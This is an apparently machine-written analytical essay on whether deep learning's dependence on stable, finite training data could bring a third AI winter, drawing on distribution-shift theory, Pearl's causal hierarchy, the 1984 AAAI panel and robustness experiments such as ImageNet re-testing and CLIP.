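# Whether deep learning's dependence on stable, finite data will bring a third AI winter

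## The argument for a third AI winter

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence research and interest in it fall sharply. Histories of the field usually count two, one starting in the mid-1970s and the other in the late 1980s. The present boom began in about 2012 and is based almost entirely on deep learning, a technique in which developers adjust the connections of a many-layered neural network until its outputs fit a large set of examples.

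Some critics expect the current AI boom to end as the earlier ones did. They hold that deep learning works only where the world resembles its training data, that it picks up correlations without representing cause and effect, and that investors have paid for something much more general. Once investors notice, these critics argue, they will withdraw their money and a third winter will begin.

### How a deep network learns

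A neural network is a mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the input units hold the brightness of each pixel and the output units stand for the ten possible answers. The layers between them are called hidden layers, and a network is "deep" if it has several. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next.

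The weights start out arbitrary, so the network's answers are useless at first. During training, a program shows the network an image, compares its output with the correct label, and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error (back-propagation). It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error (gradient descent). After enough repetitions, the weights hold a mapping from images to labels. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the boom, had sixty million weights and took six days to train, according to Chawla, Nakov and colleagues (2022) in *Ten Years after ImageNet*, a review of the decade that followed. A large language model learns in much the same way, except that the program hides a word in a text and the network predicts it, so nobody needs to label the data.

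The review also gives the formal version, and the weak point of the method is already visible in it. Suppose that inputs x and right answers y come from some fixed but unknown probability distribution P(x, y). Training takes n samples from P and looks for weights w that make the average error on them small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

Here f is the network and ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. The developer wants a small average error over all of P, but nobody can compute that without knowing P, so the developer uses the average error over the examples instead. This is reasonable as long as future cases come from the same P. If conditions change and the cases come from a different distribution (a distribution shift), a low training error is no longer much evidence that the network will do well on them.

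Even if the data does not shift, a network has to handle cases that were not in its training set. It can interpolate, estimating the answer from nearby examples, when a new case lies among those it was trained on, but it has to extrapolate when the case lies outside the region they cover. The psychologist Gary Marcus showed the difference in 1997 with a very small experiment, which he describes again in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). He trained networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks correctly copied those numbers and some even numbers they had not been trained on, but they failed on every odd number, returning 14 when given 15, for example.

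The error makes sense because even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the output unit for the last digit never had to switch on during training. The training examples were equally consistent with the rule Marcus had in mind, which was to copy the whole number, and with copying every digit except the last and writing 0 there. Adding hidden units or layers made no difference. Marcus acknowledges that these networks were tiny by present standards, and it is unclear how much of the result carries over to systems with billions of weights.

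### Marcus's appraisal

Marcus, then at New York University, raised ten concerns about deep learning in a 2018 essay that remains the best early statement of the pessimistic case. He concedes that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but objects that data are never infinite. AlexNet needed about a million examples to learn roughly a thousand categories, whereas a person can use a made-up word immediately after hearing a single definition.

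A network trained on finite data does well when the test cases resemble the training cases, and Marcus collected examples of what happens when they don't. In the most striking one, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen programs that answer questions about a paragraph of text. When they inserted one irrelevant but similar-sounding sentence into the paragraph, the programs' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. The programs had relied on what researchers now call shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

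His point about causation is related. Across a population of children, height and vocabulary increase together, and a network can easily learn to predict one from the other. But it has no built-in way to represent the reason, which is that children grow and learn words over the same years. The prediction works as long as one only observes children. It doesn't help predict what happens when someone intervenes to change one of the variables, since making a child taller would not teach the child any words.

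The essay's claim about a stable world, which later writers have relied on heavily, is only two sentences long. According to the essay, deep learning should work best where the rules never change, as in the board game Go, and less well in politics or economics. Its only example is Google Flu Trends, a forecasting system that did well at first and then went badly wrong.

Marcus turned to funding only after all this. He recalled the winter of the 1970s, which he said followed the Lighthill report, a damning British review published in 1973, and he worried that prominent people were promising automation that the technology could not deliver. If driverless cars disappointed too, he thought, the whole field might suffer a sharp downturn in popularity and funding. He presented this as a conditional warning, not a forecast. His largest fear, though, was that researchers would spend too long refining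 one limited family of methods. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several.

Parts of the essay are now out of date. Marcus wrote that nobody, as far as he knew, had even tried to use deep learning on commonsense questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Four years later, Chawla and colleagues described GPT-3, an early large language model, as quite good at learning a new task from a few examples. That weakens the claim that deep learning always needs thousands of examples, although GPT-3 could do this only after training on an enormous amount of text.

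### Static and changing worlds

*Ten Years after ImageNet* applied the point about stability to deep learning in general. It described deep learning as indisputably powerful for static prediction, such as working out the shape of a protein, but expressed much more doubt about settings that change over time. Data-driven models had largely failed to predict the course of the COVID-19 pandemic, and older models written as differential equations had proved more robust. Fully autonomous cars had not arrived despite huge investment, and healthcare had gained less than people expected. The paper warned that the failure of a flagship project of this kind could set off another AI winter.

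The evidence in that passage is thin. It cites a magazine article for the pandemic, a popular article for the cars and nothing for healthcare. The examples also conflate two problems. A new virus changes the process that a forecaster is trying to predict, and it is hard to see how more data from before 2020 would have helped with the pandemic. A driverless car that meets a mattress on the motorway is mostly facing a rare event in an unchanged world, and more driving data might well help it cope.

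The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has the most careful version of the claim. His stable-world principle, stated in *Psychological AI* (2023), is that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. He draws on decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a "small world" one can list every future state and consequence in advance, as in a lottery or a game with fixed rules. In a "large world" the list is incomplete or changes in unforeseen ways, so there is no meaningful probability distribution to learn. This goes beyond distribution shift, which assumes there is a new distribution to find.

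Gigerenzer also points out that the usual way of testing algorithms hides the problem. Developers train an algorithm on part of their data and test it on the rest. Both parts come from the same population, so the test takes place in a small world even when the algorithm will be used in a large one.

His main example is Google Flu Trends, which used search queries to estimate flu-related doctor visits. Google's engineers sifted 50 million queries, kept 45 variables and trained the system on data from 2003 to 2007. When swine flu broke out in spring 2009, outside the usual flu season, the system underestimated visits for months. After the engineers raised the number of variables to about 160, it overestimated visits in 100 of 108 weeks. Between 2007 and 2015, Google's system had an average error of 20%, compared with 9% for a rule that repeats the previous week's figure.

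That is a bad result for big data, but it doesn't settle much about deep learning, since the engineers designed the system years before the 2012 revival. Gigerenzer also reports a later comparison that did include a neural network. No model beat the simple rule at forecasting one to two weeks ahead, but the neural network gave the best forecasts three to four weeks ahead. Flu is about as unstable as anything in his article, so instability alone doesn't determine which method will forecast better. The principle describes where complex algorithms have an advantage, which doesn't imply that they must fail everywhere else.

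### Five steps

Put together, the case for a third winter looks like this:

1. A deep learning system is reliable only so far as the cases it meets resemble its training data.
2. The world changes, and the supply of new training data is finite.
3. Systems therefore fail in use, or stop improving.
4. Investors committed their money on the assumption that this would not happen.
5. Their disappointment leads to cuts deep enough to reach research.

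The argument does not appear in quite this form in Marcus's writing or the 2022 review. When Marcus wrote that data are finite, for instance, he meant that there are never enough examples to cover every case. The worry that developers will use up the available text is separate, and the second step depends on both. The first three steps are claims about technology, the fourth is about what investors believed, and the fifth is about how institutions behave. Evidence for one provides very little support for the others, and any step can be true even if the next is false.

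A system that depends entirely on new cases resembling its training data can keep working well if its domain does not change. The rules of Go and the way proteins fold, for example, stay the same. Where the world does change, developers can retrain on newer data or include a wider range of examples from the start. Marcus grants that widening the range helps with images but insists that it is not a general solution. Limited data also does not have to stop progress if better methods can learn more from the same examples.

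Frequent AI failures would hurt investors only if they had expected better. A company that buys AI for a few narrow jobs and checks the results has already allowed for mistakes.

Disappointment does not always bring a winter either. Driverless cars are a good test because Marcus had named them in advance as a possible trigger. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists promises for 2020, including a headline forecast of ten million self-driving cars on the road, and notes that none came true. Yet in October 2022 Chawla and colleagues still described governments investing heavily in AI and large technology companies making lucrative job offers. The failure of driverless cars to arrive on time had not brought a winter, perhaps because the field had other successes by then.

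As an illustration, if each of the argument's five steps has an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the whole chain has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The probability of a winter could be higher, because funding could also collapse for reasons unrelated to the limits of deep learning, such as a credit crisis.

### The panel of 1984

The fifth step is much older than deep learning. The phrase "AI winter" first became known through a public discussion of that step, a 1984 panel held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, on whether expectations had become too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) gives the transcript.

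Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case. Within five years, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large American military programme, collapses because its autonomous vehicles won't run. Japan's rival Fifth Generation project makes no progress, every start-up fails and the big companies lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said that some people called this condition the "AI Winter". He thought even a milder version was unlikely, but the shortened passage that Mitchell quotes as his warning omits that remark.

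His Yale colleague Roger Schank was gloomier. He said large companies were setting up AI groups and filling them with people who had read one book on the subject. He expected the groups to produce less than their employers hoped, and company presidents to complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense. Government research money, he thought, would follow the opinion of big business, regardless of what the press or the public believed.

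Ron Ohlander, who spoke for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, expected a shakeout among the firms selling expert systems (programs that reasoned with hand-written rules taken from human specialists). He thought government funding would hold steady or even rise, because a few important successes would outweigh many failures. When an audience member reminded him that DARPA had cut back its speech research in the 1970s, he replied that most of its AI programme had stayed intact.

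John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon made the most direct challenge. He went through four kinds of false expectation, for example that an AI system never makes mistakes or that anyone can build one after a day's tutorial, and could not see why any of them would make a disappointed customer stop paying for research. He thought people who got something useful, if less than they had hoped for, would simply become better informed. An audience member from a large company supported him, saying that his group of four would pick applications with some incremental value and was already trying to drop the term "AI".

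Mitchell dates the start of a new winter to about five years after the panel, so the reassurances proved wrong. John McDermott's question is still a good one, though, because unmet expectations lead to budget cuts only if the people who control the money decide to cut research in response.

### What would count as a winter

A forecast of an AI winter is of little use unless people can later agree on whether it happened. The definition at the start of this section mentions funding and interest, and both have measurable signs. In a winter, total research funding from governments and companies should fall for several years in a row, since one bad year could be an accident of budgeting. The number of researchers and students should also fall. People should begin to avoid the label "AI", as in 1990, when Mitchell finished her doctorate and was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence"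 out of her job applications.

These signs can conflict. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) that the AI community expanded steadily through the 1970s, citing growth in organisations, conference attendance and class enrolment. By his figures, membership of the main AI interest group in American computing rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. If some large grants shrank while membership grew this much, "winter" is at best a partly accurate description of the period.

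The label is the least reliable of the three, because researchers can change it without changing their work. *Between the Booms* (2024) observes that, until recently, neural networks would have been labeled machine learning or big data rather than AI. Statistics based only on the label will therefore make lean years look worse than they were, and will probably exaggerate booms too.

A fall in share prices may lead to an AI winter, but is not one itself. Investors can decide within a week to pay less for a company's future profits without any research budget changing. Chawla and colleagues note that large private companies now develop the most advanced AI, and that the five biggest employers have a median AI staff of about eighteen thousand. Much of the research therefore depends on company budgets, so a financial shock can affect it more directly than in 1984, when Schank's disappointed executives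 still had to go through the Secretary of Defense.

A technical plateau is different from an AI winter. Marcus opened his essay with a remark by François Chollet, then at Google, that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech by 2016 or 2017. Chollet may well have been right about those two problems, and the field shifted its effort to other problems.

A deliberate pause, in which a developer or government stops training new systems because it considers them dangerous, also does not count as an AI winter. The funding and researchers are still there, and the usual reason for stopping is that the systems can do too much. A pause lasting years might eventually drive researchers out and show up in the same statistics as a winter, but it would not support the argument that deep learning had failed to deliver.

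## What theory says about learning from fixed data

The argument for a third AI winter starts from the claim that a deep learning system does well only to the extent that new cases resemble its training data. Only a weaker version of this claim is provable, and a lot depends on the kind of data the system learned from.

### One fixed distribution

A large random sample usually resembles the population it came from, which is the reason to trust an opinion poll and also the reason to expect a network that fits its examples to do well on new cases.

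Most guarantees in learning theory rest on an assumption stated in Ben-David (2012), *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*: training and test cases all come independently from the same fixed probability distribution. "Independently" means that drawing one case doesn't change the chances of drawing the next. The standard guarantees hold for every possible distribution, so nobody has to know which one the data come from. But they don't apply when the test cases come from a different distribution than the training cases. For example, a large poll of Ohio is evidence about Texas only if there is some reason to think that the two states vote alike.

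### A bound on error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied what happens when the distribution changes. Their learner trains under one set of conditions and then works under another, with few or no labelled examples from the new conditions. For any rule h that the learner could choose, they proved that

error of h in the new conditions ≤ error of h in the training conditions + D + λ

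D is the divergence between the two sets of conditions. Any two rules that the learner could have chosen disagree at some rate under the old conditions and at some rate under the new ones, and D is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of rules. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) defines it this way, while some other papers use twice the quantity and halve it in the formula. λ is the joint error, the smallest total of error under the old conditions plus error under the new ones that any single available rule can achieve.

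The proof compares h with h*, the rule with the smallest joint error. Under the new conditions, h can be wrong only where h* is also wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most D more often than under the old conditions, where they could disagree only when at least one of them was wrong. Adding up these frequencies gives the bound.

A developer can measure the training error directly. Estimating D takes only unlabelled cases, because one can see that two rules disagree without knowing which is right. The joint error is harder to estimate because it depends on the right answers under the new conditions, which the developer usually doesn't have. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David's point that if the joint error is large, no available rule does well under both the old and new conditions, and training on the old data alone is hopeless. Gigerenzer's "large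 worlds" are harder still, because there may be no settled new distribution on which to define an error.

### Ducks at a poultry show

Suppose a program must classify equal numbers of duck and hen photographs using one of two rules. The background rule labels a photograph "duck" if it contains water, and is right for 95% of the training photographs. The shape rule relies on the bill and is right for 90%, because some bills are blurred. If the program is then used at a poultry show, where the backdrops are unrelated to the species, the background rule is right 50% of the time and the shape rule is still right 90% of the time.

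This calculation assumes that each rule errs equally often on ducks and hens, and that the two rules make their mistakes independently. The rules disagree in 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14% of cases in the training photographs and 50% of cases at the show, so D is 36 percentage points. The shape rule has the smaller joint error, so λ is 10% + 10% = 20%.

| | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
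| Error in the training photographs | 5% | 10% |
| Upper limit on error at the show, from the bound | 61% | 66% |
| Actual error at the show | 50% | 10% |

Both limits hold, but ranking the rules by them gives the wrong order. This would happen with other numbers too. D and λ are the same for every rule, so the rule with the lowest training error always has the lowest limit.

Collecting more photographs of the same kind doesn't help. The background rule makes about 50 mistakes per thousand photographs and the shape rule about 100, and a million photographs would only make that difference clearer. Combining the two cues doesn't help either, because when they disagree in the training photographs, the background is right about 68% of the time (0.095 ÷ 0.14). A program that learns the shortcut of always following the background is therefore as accurate on those photographs as the two cues allow.

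Different photographs do help. If a share p of the training set comes from poultry shows, the background rule's accuracy falls to 95% minus 45p percentage points, which is below the shape rule's 90% once p exceeds about 11%. Even twenty labelled photographs from the show would probably be enough to choose between the two rules, since the shape rule would get about 18 right and the background rule about 10. Unlabelled photographs are less useful. They would show the owner that the rules now disagree half the time, but the rules would disagree just as often if the shapes had become uninformative and the backgrounds had stayed reliable.

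Real networks choose among an enormous number of rules, and the general results are less encouraging. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the old and new conditions relate. Most of those examples can be unlabelled, though, which makes them fairly cheap to collect. A popular remedy is to train the network to extract features that look alike under both sets of conditions. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a simple counterexample in which the features match and the training error is low, but the network still fails under the new conditions because the relation between features and answers has changed.

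A system can stay accurate when conditions change, even without a guarantee that it will. The bound is only an upper limit on error, and a very loose one, allowing up to 66% error for a rule that actually errs 10% of the time. With a class of rules as rich as a large network's, D can come close to 1, and then the bound guarantees nothing. Only experiments can measure how much accuracy real networks lose.

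### Pearl's three levels

A person choosing a rule for the poultry show wouldn't need the labelled photographs, because they would know that a duck has the same bill everywhere, while the background of a photograph depends on where the duck was. This is causal knowledge, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that no amount of passively collected data can supply it.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

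- **Association** is about what seeing one thing tells us about another. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a shop can learn this from its sales records.
- **Intervention** is about what happens if someone changes something, such as doubling the price of toothpaste. Sales records alone don't answer this, even if the price was once that high, because the shop may have raised it during a shortage that also changed how customers behaved.
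- **Counterfactual** questions ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. How much would Joe, who left college after two years, earn if he had finished? No experiment can rerun Joe's life.

In Pearl's notation, P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where we observe x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets x from outside. He holds that passive observation can't yield P(y | do(x)) "regardless of how big the data". He placed deep learning at the level of association, because training only improves some measure of fit to the observed data.

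For example, two variables, X and Y, might each equal 1 half the time and agree in 80% of cases. X could be a coin flip that Y copies with 80% reliability, Y could be the coin flip that X copies, or both could depend on a hidden third variable, as height and vocabulary both depend on age in Marcus's example.

| Explanation | Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 after setting Y to 1 |
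|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three explanations predict exactly the same observations, so a network could train on a billion pairs and still have no basis for choosing among them. An experimenter who sets X to 1 a hundred times will see Y equal 1 about 80 times if X causes Y, and about 50 times otherwise. That difference is nearly always large enough to tell whether X causes Y.

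In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the causal hierarchy theorem for structural causal models, which describe a system by giving each variable a function that sets its value from its causes and some random background factors. If someone picked such a model at random, then with probability 1 its observations would leave some questions about interventions open, and even complete experimental data would leave some counterfactual questions open. The gap between observation and intervention has no exceptions, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also notes, because for every model there is another that produces the same observations but different effects of interventions.

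Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented drug to show how misleading observations can be. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, against 32% of those who don't. Yet if officials gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The only people who survive after taking it are the quarter of the population with a natural resistance to the disease. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly for a symptom that only resistant people develop, so most of the people who take it had better prospects to begin with.

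The theorem doesn't make it impossible to learn about causes from observations. But doing so takes assumptions as well as data. Suppose the hospital had recorded each patient's resistance r, and a researcher knew that resistance was the only thing distorting the comparison. A standard adjustment formula would then give the right answer from the observations alone:

P(survive | do(drug)) = Σ P(survive | drug, r) P(r) = 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25

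The records supply every number in this calculation. They don't supply the knowledge that resistance is the right thing to adjust for.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Pearl also wrote that coping with a changed environment requires a causal model. One could object that a large network might cope without one, since it can exploit many non-causal regularities. Richens and Everitt (2024) tried to settle this with a proof in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

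Suppose an agent makes a decision and receives a payoff in an environment where someone may intervene. If the agent's decisions stay close to the best possible across a large enough set of interventions, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from those decisions alone. The model becomes more accurate as the decisions get closer to the best possible, and it is exact for a perfect agent.

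A simplified version of the method uses two variables, X and Y. An experimenter offers the agent a ticket that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if Y equals 1, so it is worth buying only if the probability of a payout is above 60%. She announces that she will force Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise set X to 1. If X causes Y, and setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.8, the chance of a payout is 0.8 × (1 − q), and a perfect agent stops buying once q reaches 0.25. Anyone who sees where the agent stops can recover the effect of X on Y by calculating 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. The agent couldn't have stopped in the right place unless its policy contained that number in some form.

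Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to judge their risks she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that matched her would need a similar model of these effects.

The theorem requires a highly robust agent, one that can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, although it may be told which intervention has taken place. Coping with unannounced changes is harder, so the conclusion covers that case too. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment that determines its payoff. This condition allows a program that labels images but excludes robots, for example. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective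 on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, where mediation means that decisions do affect the environment.

Both sides of the argument about deep learning can use this result. A critic can point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leaves undetermined, and so can't be robust in this strong sense. An optimist can answer that the theorem doesn't rule out a neural network learning such a model, and that training across many different conditions rewards it for doing so. The optimist can also make the more practical point that a deployed system meets only some of the possible changes. The shape rule, for example, works well at the poultry show even though it is hardly a causal model.

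Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, took up agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They proved that an agent able to achieve goals with many steps must contain a model of what its actions lead to. If an action leads to some outcome with true probability P, one can recover that probability from the agent's behaviour with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

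where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 0.5 and no failures, the error is at most 0.10 for n = 51 and 0.05 for n = 201. An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model at all.

The proof of this wider result assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment and that the probabilities governing the environment never change. The result therefore covers long-range competence only in a stable world and doesn't address Gigerenzer's worry about unstable ones.

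### Theorems about past winters

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, connect formal limits to the history of funding. They describe three barriers. A method may be unable to represent the right answer, may need too much computation to find it, or may need too many examples. The perceptron, a single-layer network from the 1950s, is a simple example of the first because it can't compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Whatever its weights, it gets at least one of the four cases wrong. They define a method as being in a "winter regime" when at least two of the barriers apply at once.

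Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar write that economics, hardware and institutions also shaped the winters, and they call mathematical fragility a necessary but not sufficient condition for that kind of collapse. Their evidence of two winters that coincided with formal barriers is compatible with necessity, but it doesn't show that funders would never abandon a method without such flaws. Their central proposition also adds little. It states that if two barriers bind, a system must show at least one of three problems, but these problems are largely the barriers in other words. They call the proposition a synthesis of known results and claim no new impossibility theorem.

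It is also hard to tell when a theoretical barrier limits a system in practice. By the paper's rule of thumb, a classical guarantee that training error is within five percentage points of true error requires roughly 3,200 examples per weight. AlexNet, with its sixty million weights, would have needed about 190 billion labelled images, but it worked with about a million. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar recognize that the classical guarantees fail to explain why large networks work, and they judge that the barriers tend not to limit today's systems in practice. That seems right, but if we can only learn from practice whether a barrier limits a system, the theory can't give much advance warning of a winter.

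The paper does not include distribution shift or causation among its barriers, so it does not directly support the claim that deep learning needs a stable world. It is more relevant to the concern about finite data. It cites a fitted formula in which a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its training data grows, with an exponent of about 0.095. At that rate, halving the part of the error that comes from limited data takes roughly 1,500 times as much data. The formula therefore implies that adding data brings slow improvement, but not that improvement suddenly stops at some point.

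### Data that contains experiments

The theorems show that low error on old data can't guarantee low error under arbitrary new conditions, and that more passive observation of the same variables won't by itself reveal which causes which. They don't establish how often the conditions that matter change, which regularities real networks learn, or how much causal structure a network can learn from the data its developers use.

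That last question matters because much of this data is not purely observational. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results, at the level of intervention. An internet company runs an experiment when it shows two versions of a page to random groups of visitors, and so does a program when it changes a line of code and runs the tests again. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out learning the effects of actions a system tries, but learning effects that no one has tested requires some further assumption that connects them to the tested ones.

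Text can contain knowledge about interventions, even though a language model learns from it by predicting words that other people wrote, which looks like pure association. Those words include reports of clinical trials, repair manuals, and accounts of what happened after a government raised a tax. A sentence reporting that patients randomly assigned a drug died more often is an observation about words, but it also describes the result of an intervention on patients. By the theorem, answering an interventional question requires interventional knowledge, but that knowledge can come from someone else's experiment. For the puzzle about X and Y, one trustworthy report that somebody set X to 1 a hundred times, and that Y was 1 in 81 of them, would be more useful than the billion pairs.

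Pearl wrote in 2018 that no learning machine in operation at the time could answer a question about an intervention it had not encountered, such as banning cigarettes. A language model today can draw on reports about tobacco taxes and smoking bans in restaurants. To predict the effects of a complete ban, it would have to combine these findings correctly and judge which still apply. The theorems don't establish whether it can, and neither do high scores on causal reasoning tests, since Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that researchers disagreed about whether the models with those scores were really reasoning about causes. Reports of experiments also go out of date. A model that learned from a 2015 drug trial can be wrong about the drug's effect today if the disease has since become resistant.

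## Experiments that change the conditions after training

Researchers usually measure how much accuracy real networks lose in new conditions by training a network, changing the conditions, and testing it again without further training.

### Altered versions of Breakout

In the video game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, one of the best deep learning methods for such games at the time, on the standard layout. They then had it play versions in which the layout was different but the ball and bricks behaved as before. For comparison, they ran their own program, the Schema Network, which learns explicit rules about which events cause which and uses them to plan.

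| Average score | A3C, screen image only | A3C, image plus object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle raised by a few pixels | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear in random places | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The middle column shows a version of A3C that received extra input marking which pixels belonged to the ball, the bricks, the walls and the paddle. The experimenters included it to make the comparison fairer, because the Schema Network receives a list of objects instead of raw pixels. The extra input helped when they raised the paddle, but hardly at all with the wall or the moving bricks.

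In another test, a brick's colour determined whether hitting it won or lost a point. The training games mixed the colours at random, while the test game put all the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C did not favour either side and averaged 1.6 with the object labels and −3.8 without them.

The paddle's height never varied during training, so a strategy tied to one row of pixels scored exactly as well as one that would work at any height. Marcus's networks had the same problem because they were trained only on even numbers. The paddle experiment is good evidence about training on a single layout, but it doesn't show what A3C would have learned from a thousand layouts.

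Another reason for caution is that all the researchers worked at Vicarious, the company that developed the Schema Network. Their table also omits A3C's score on the standard game, so readers can't calculate how many points A3C lost with each alteration. Kansky and colleagues acknowledge that their game world was much simpler than the real world, with no randomness and no uncertainty about where the objects were.

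### A second ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which AlexNet became famous. Researchers had been comparing their networks on ImageNet's fixed set of test images for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues tried to keep the conditions the same by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, used only uploads from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

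Every network was less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, chance could explain a difference of only one or two points.

An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the old test images, so that the published scores were inflated. In that case the newest networks should have lost the most, but they actually lost slightly less than the older ones. The two sets of scores lay close to a straight line:

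new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

Each point gained on the old test therefore corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the networks barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the networks scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

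"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" estimates that the drop in accuracy on new test images, collected in nearly the same way as the originals, was equivalent to about five years of progress. Such a large loss from such a small change supports the critics' view that accuracy figures are fragile. But networks that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had merely memorised a benchmark.

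### Corrupted images, natural shifts and shortcuts

Some researchers degrade the test images, for instance by adding noise, blur or artificial fog, so they know exactly what changed and by how much. Real conditions rarely change in such a controlled way. A classifier moved from one hospital to another may have to process images from different scanners and different patients at the same time. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles a benchmark of naturally occurring distribution shifts.

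A common explanation for lost accuracy is that networks learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) examines this pattern across several fields of deep learning. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) links shortcut learning to a tendency to learn the easiest features, such as the texture of an image.

Reliance on shortcuts is a good explanation for the Breakout results. It is a weaker explanation for the drop in ImageNet accuracy, because the new photographs came from the same source as the old ones and seem to have differed mainly in difficulty.

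### CLIP and the missing sketches

In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions. It can classify a picture by selecting the caption that fits best from a list of options, such as "a photo of a duck". It needs no training on ImageNet to do this.

CLIP and its successors lost much less accuracy than earlier networks when the pictures changed. One difficult test, ImageNet-Sketch, uses drawings of the ImageNet categories instead of photographs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), a version of CLIP gets 63% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs right and 42% of the sketches. A network trained only on ImageNet that gets 68% of the photographs right would be expected to get only about 14% of the sketches. CLIP also did fairly well on the re-collected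 test set, scoring 56% where Recht's line would predict 50%.

A sceptic could reply that CLIP's training data came from the internet and may already have included sketches of ducks. If so, a sketch of a duck was not a new condition, and the high score is no evidence that CLIP can generalise.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found some support for this in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that others have used to train versions of CLIP. About 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION images correctly classified about 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in the collection and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

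To find out how much the similar images mattered, the researchers removed them and trained CLIP again from scratch. They started with about 200 million LAION images plus the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet image and deleted every LAION image that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million images, or about 4%. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still about 30 points higher than one would expect from a network trained on ImageNet. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

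The deletion removed sketches of dogs that closely matched the test images, but it left many other drawings in place, including sketches of cats. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a stricter test, with a training set of about 57 million natural images and no "renditions" such as sketches. The comparison models trained on equally large samples of ordinary web data, an estimated 8% to 14% of which were renditions. CLIP did significantly worse on renditions when it trained without them, at every training set size tested.

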